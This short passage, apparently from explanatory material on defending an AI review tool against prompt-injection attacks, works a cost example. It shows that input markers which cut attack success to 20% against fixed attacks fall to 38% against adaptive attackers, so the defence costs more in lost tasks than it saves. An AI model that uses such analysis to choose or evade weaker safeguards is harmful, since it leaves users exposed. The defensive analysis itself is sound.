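The best operating point also depends on whether attackers adapt to the defence. Suppose the 20% success rate for markers came from a fixed attack set, and attackers who adapt succeed 38% of the time, against 40% with no defence. Using markers on the review tool would then save the company €1,000 a month in successful attacks but cost it €4,950 in lost tasks, so it would be better off with no defence.
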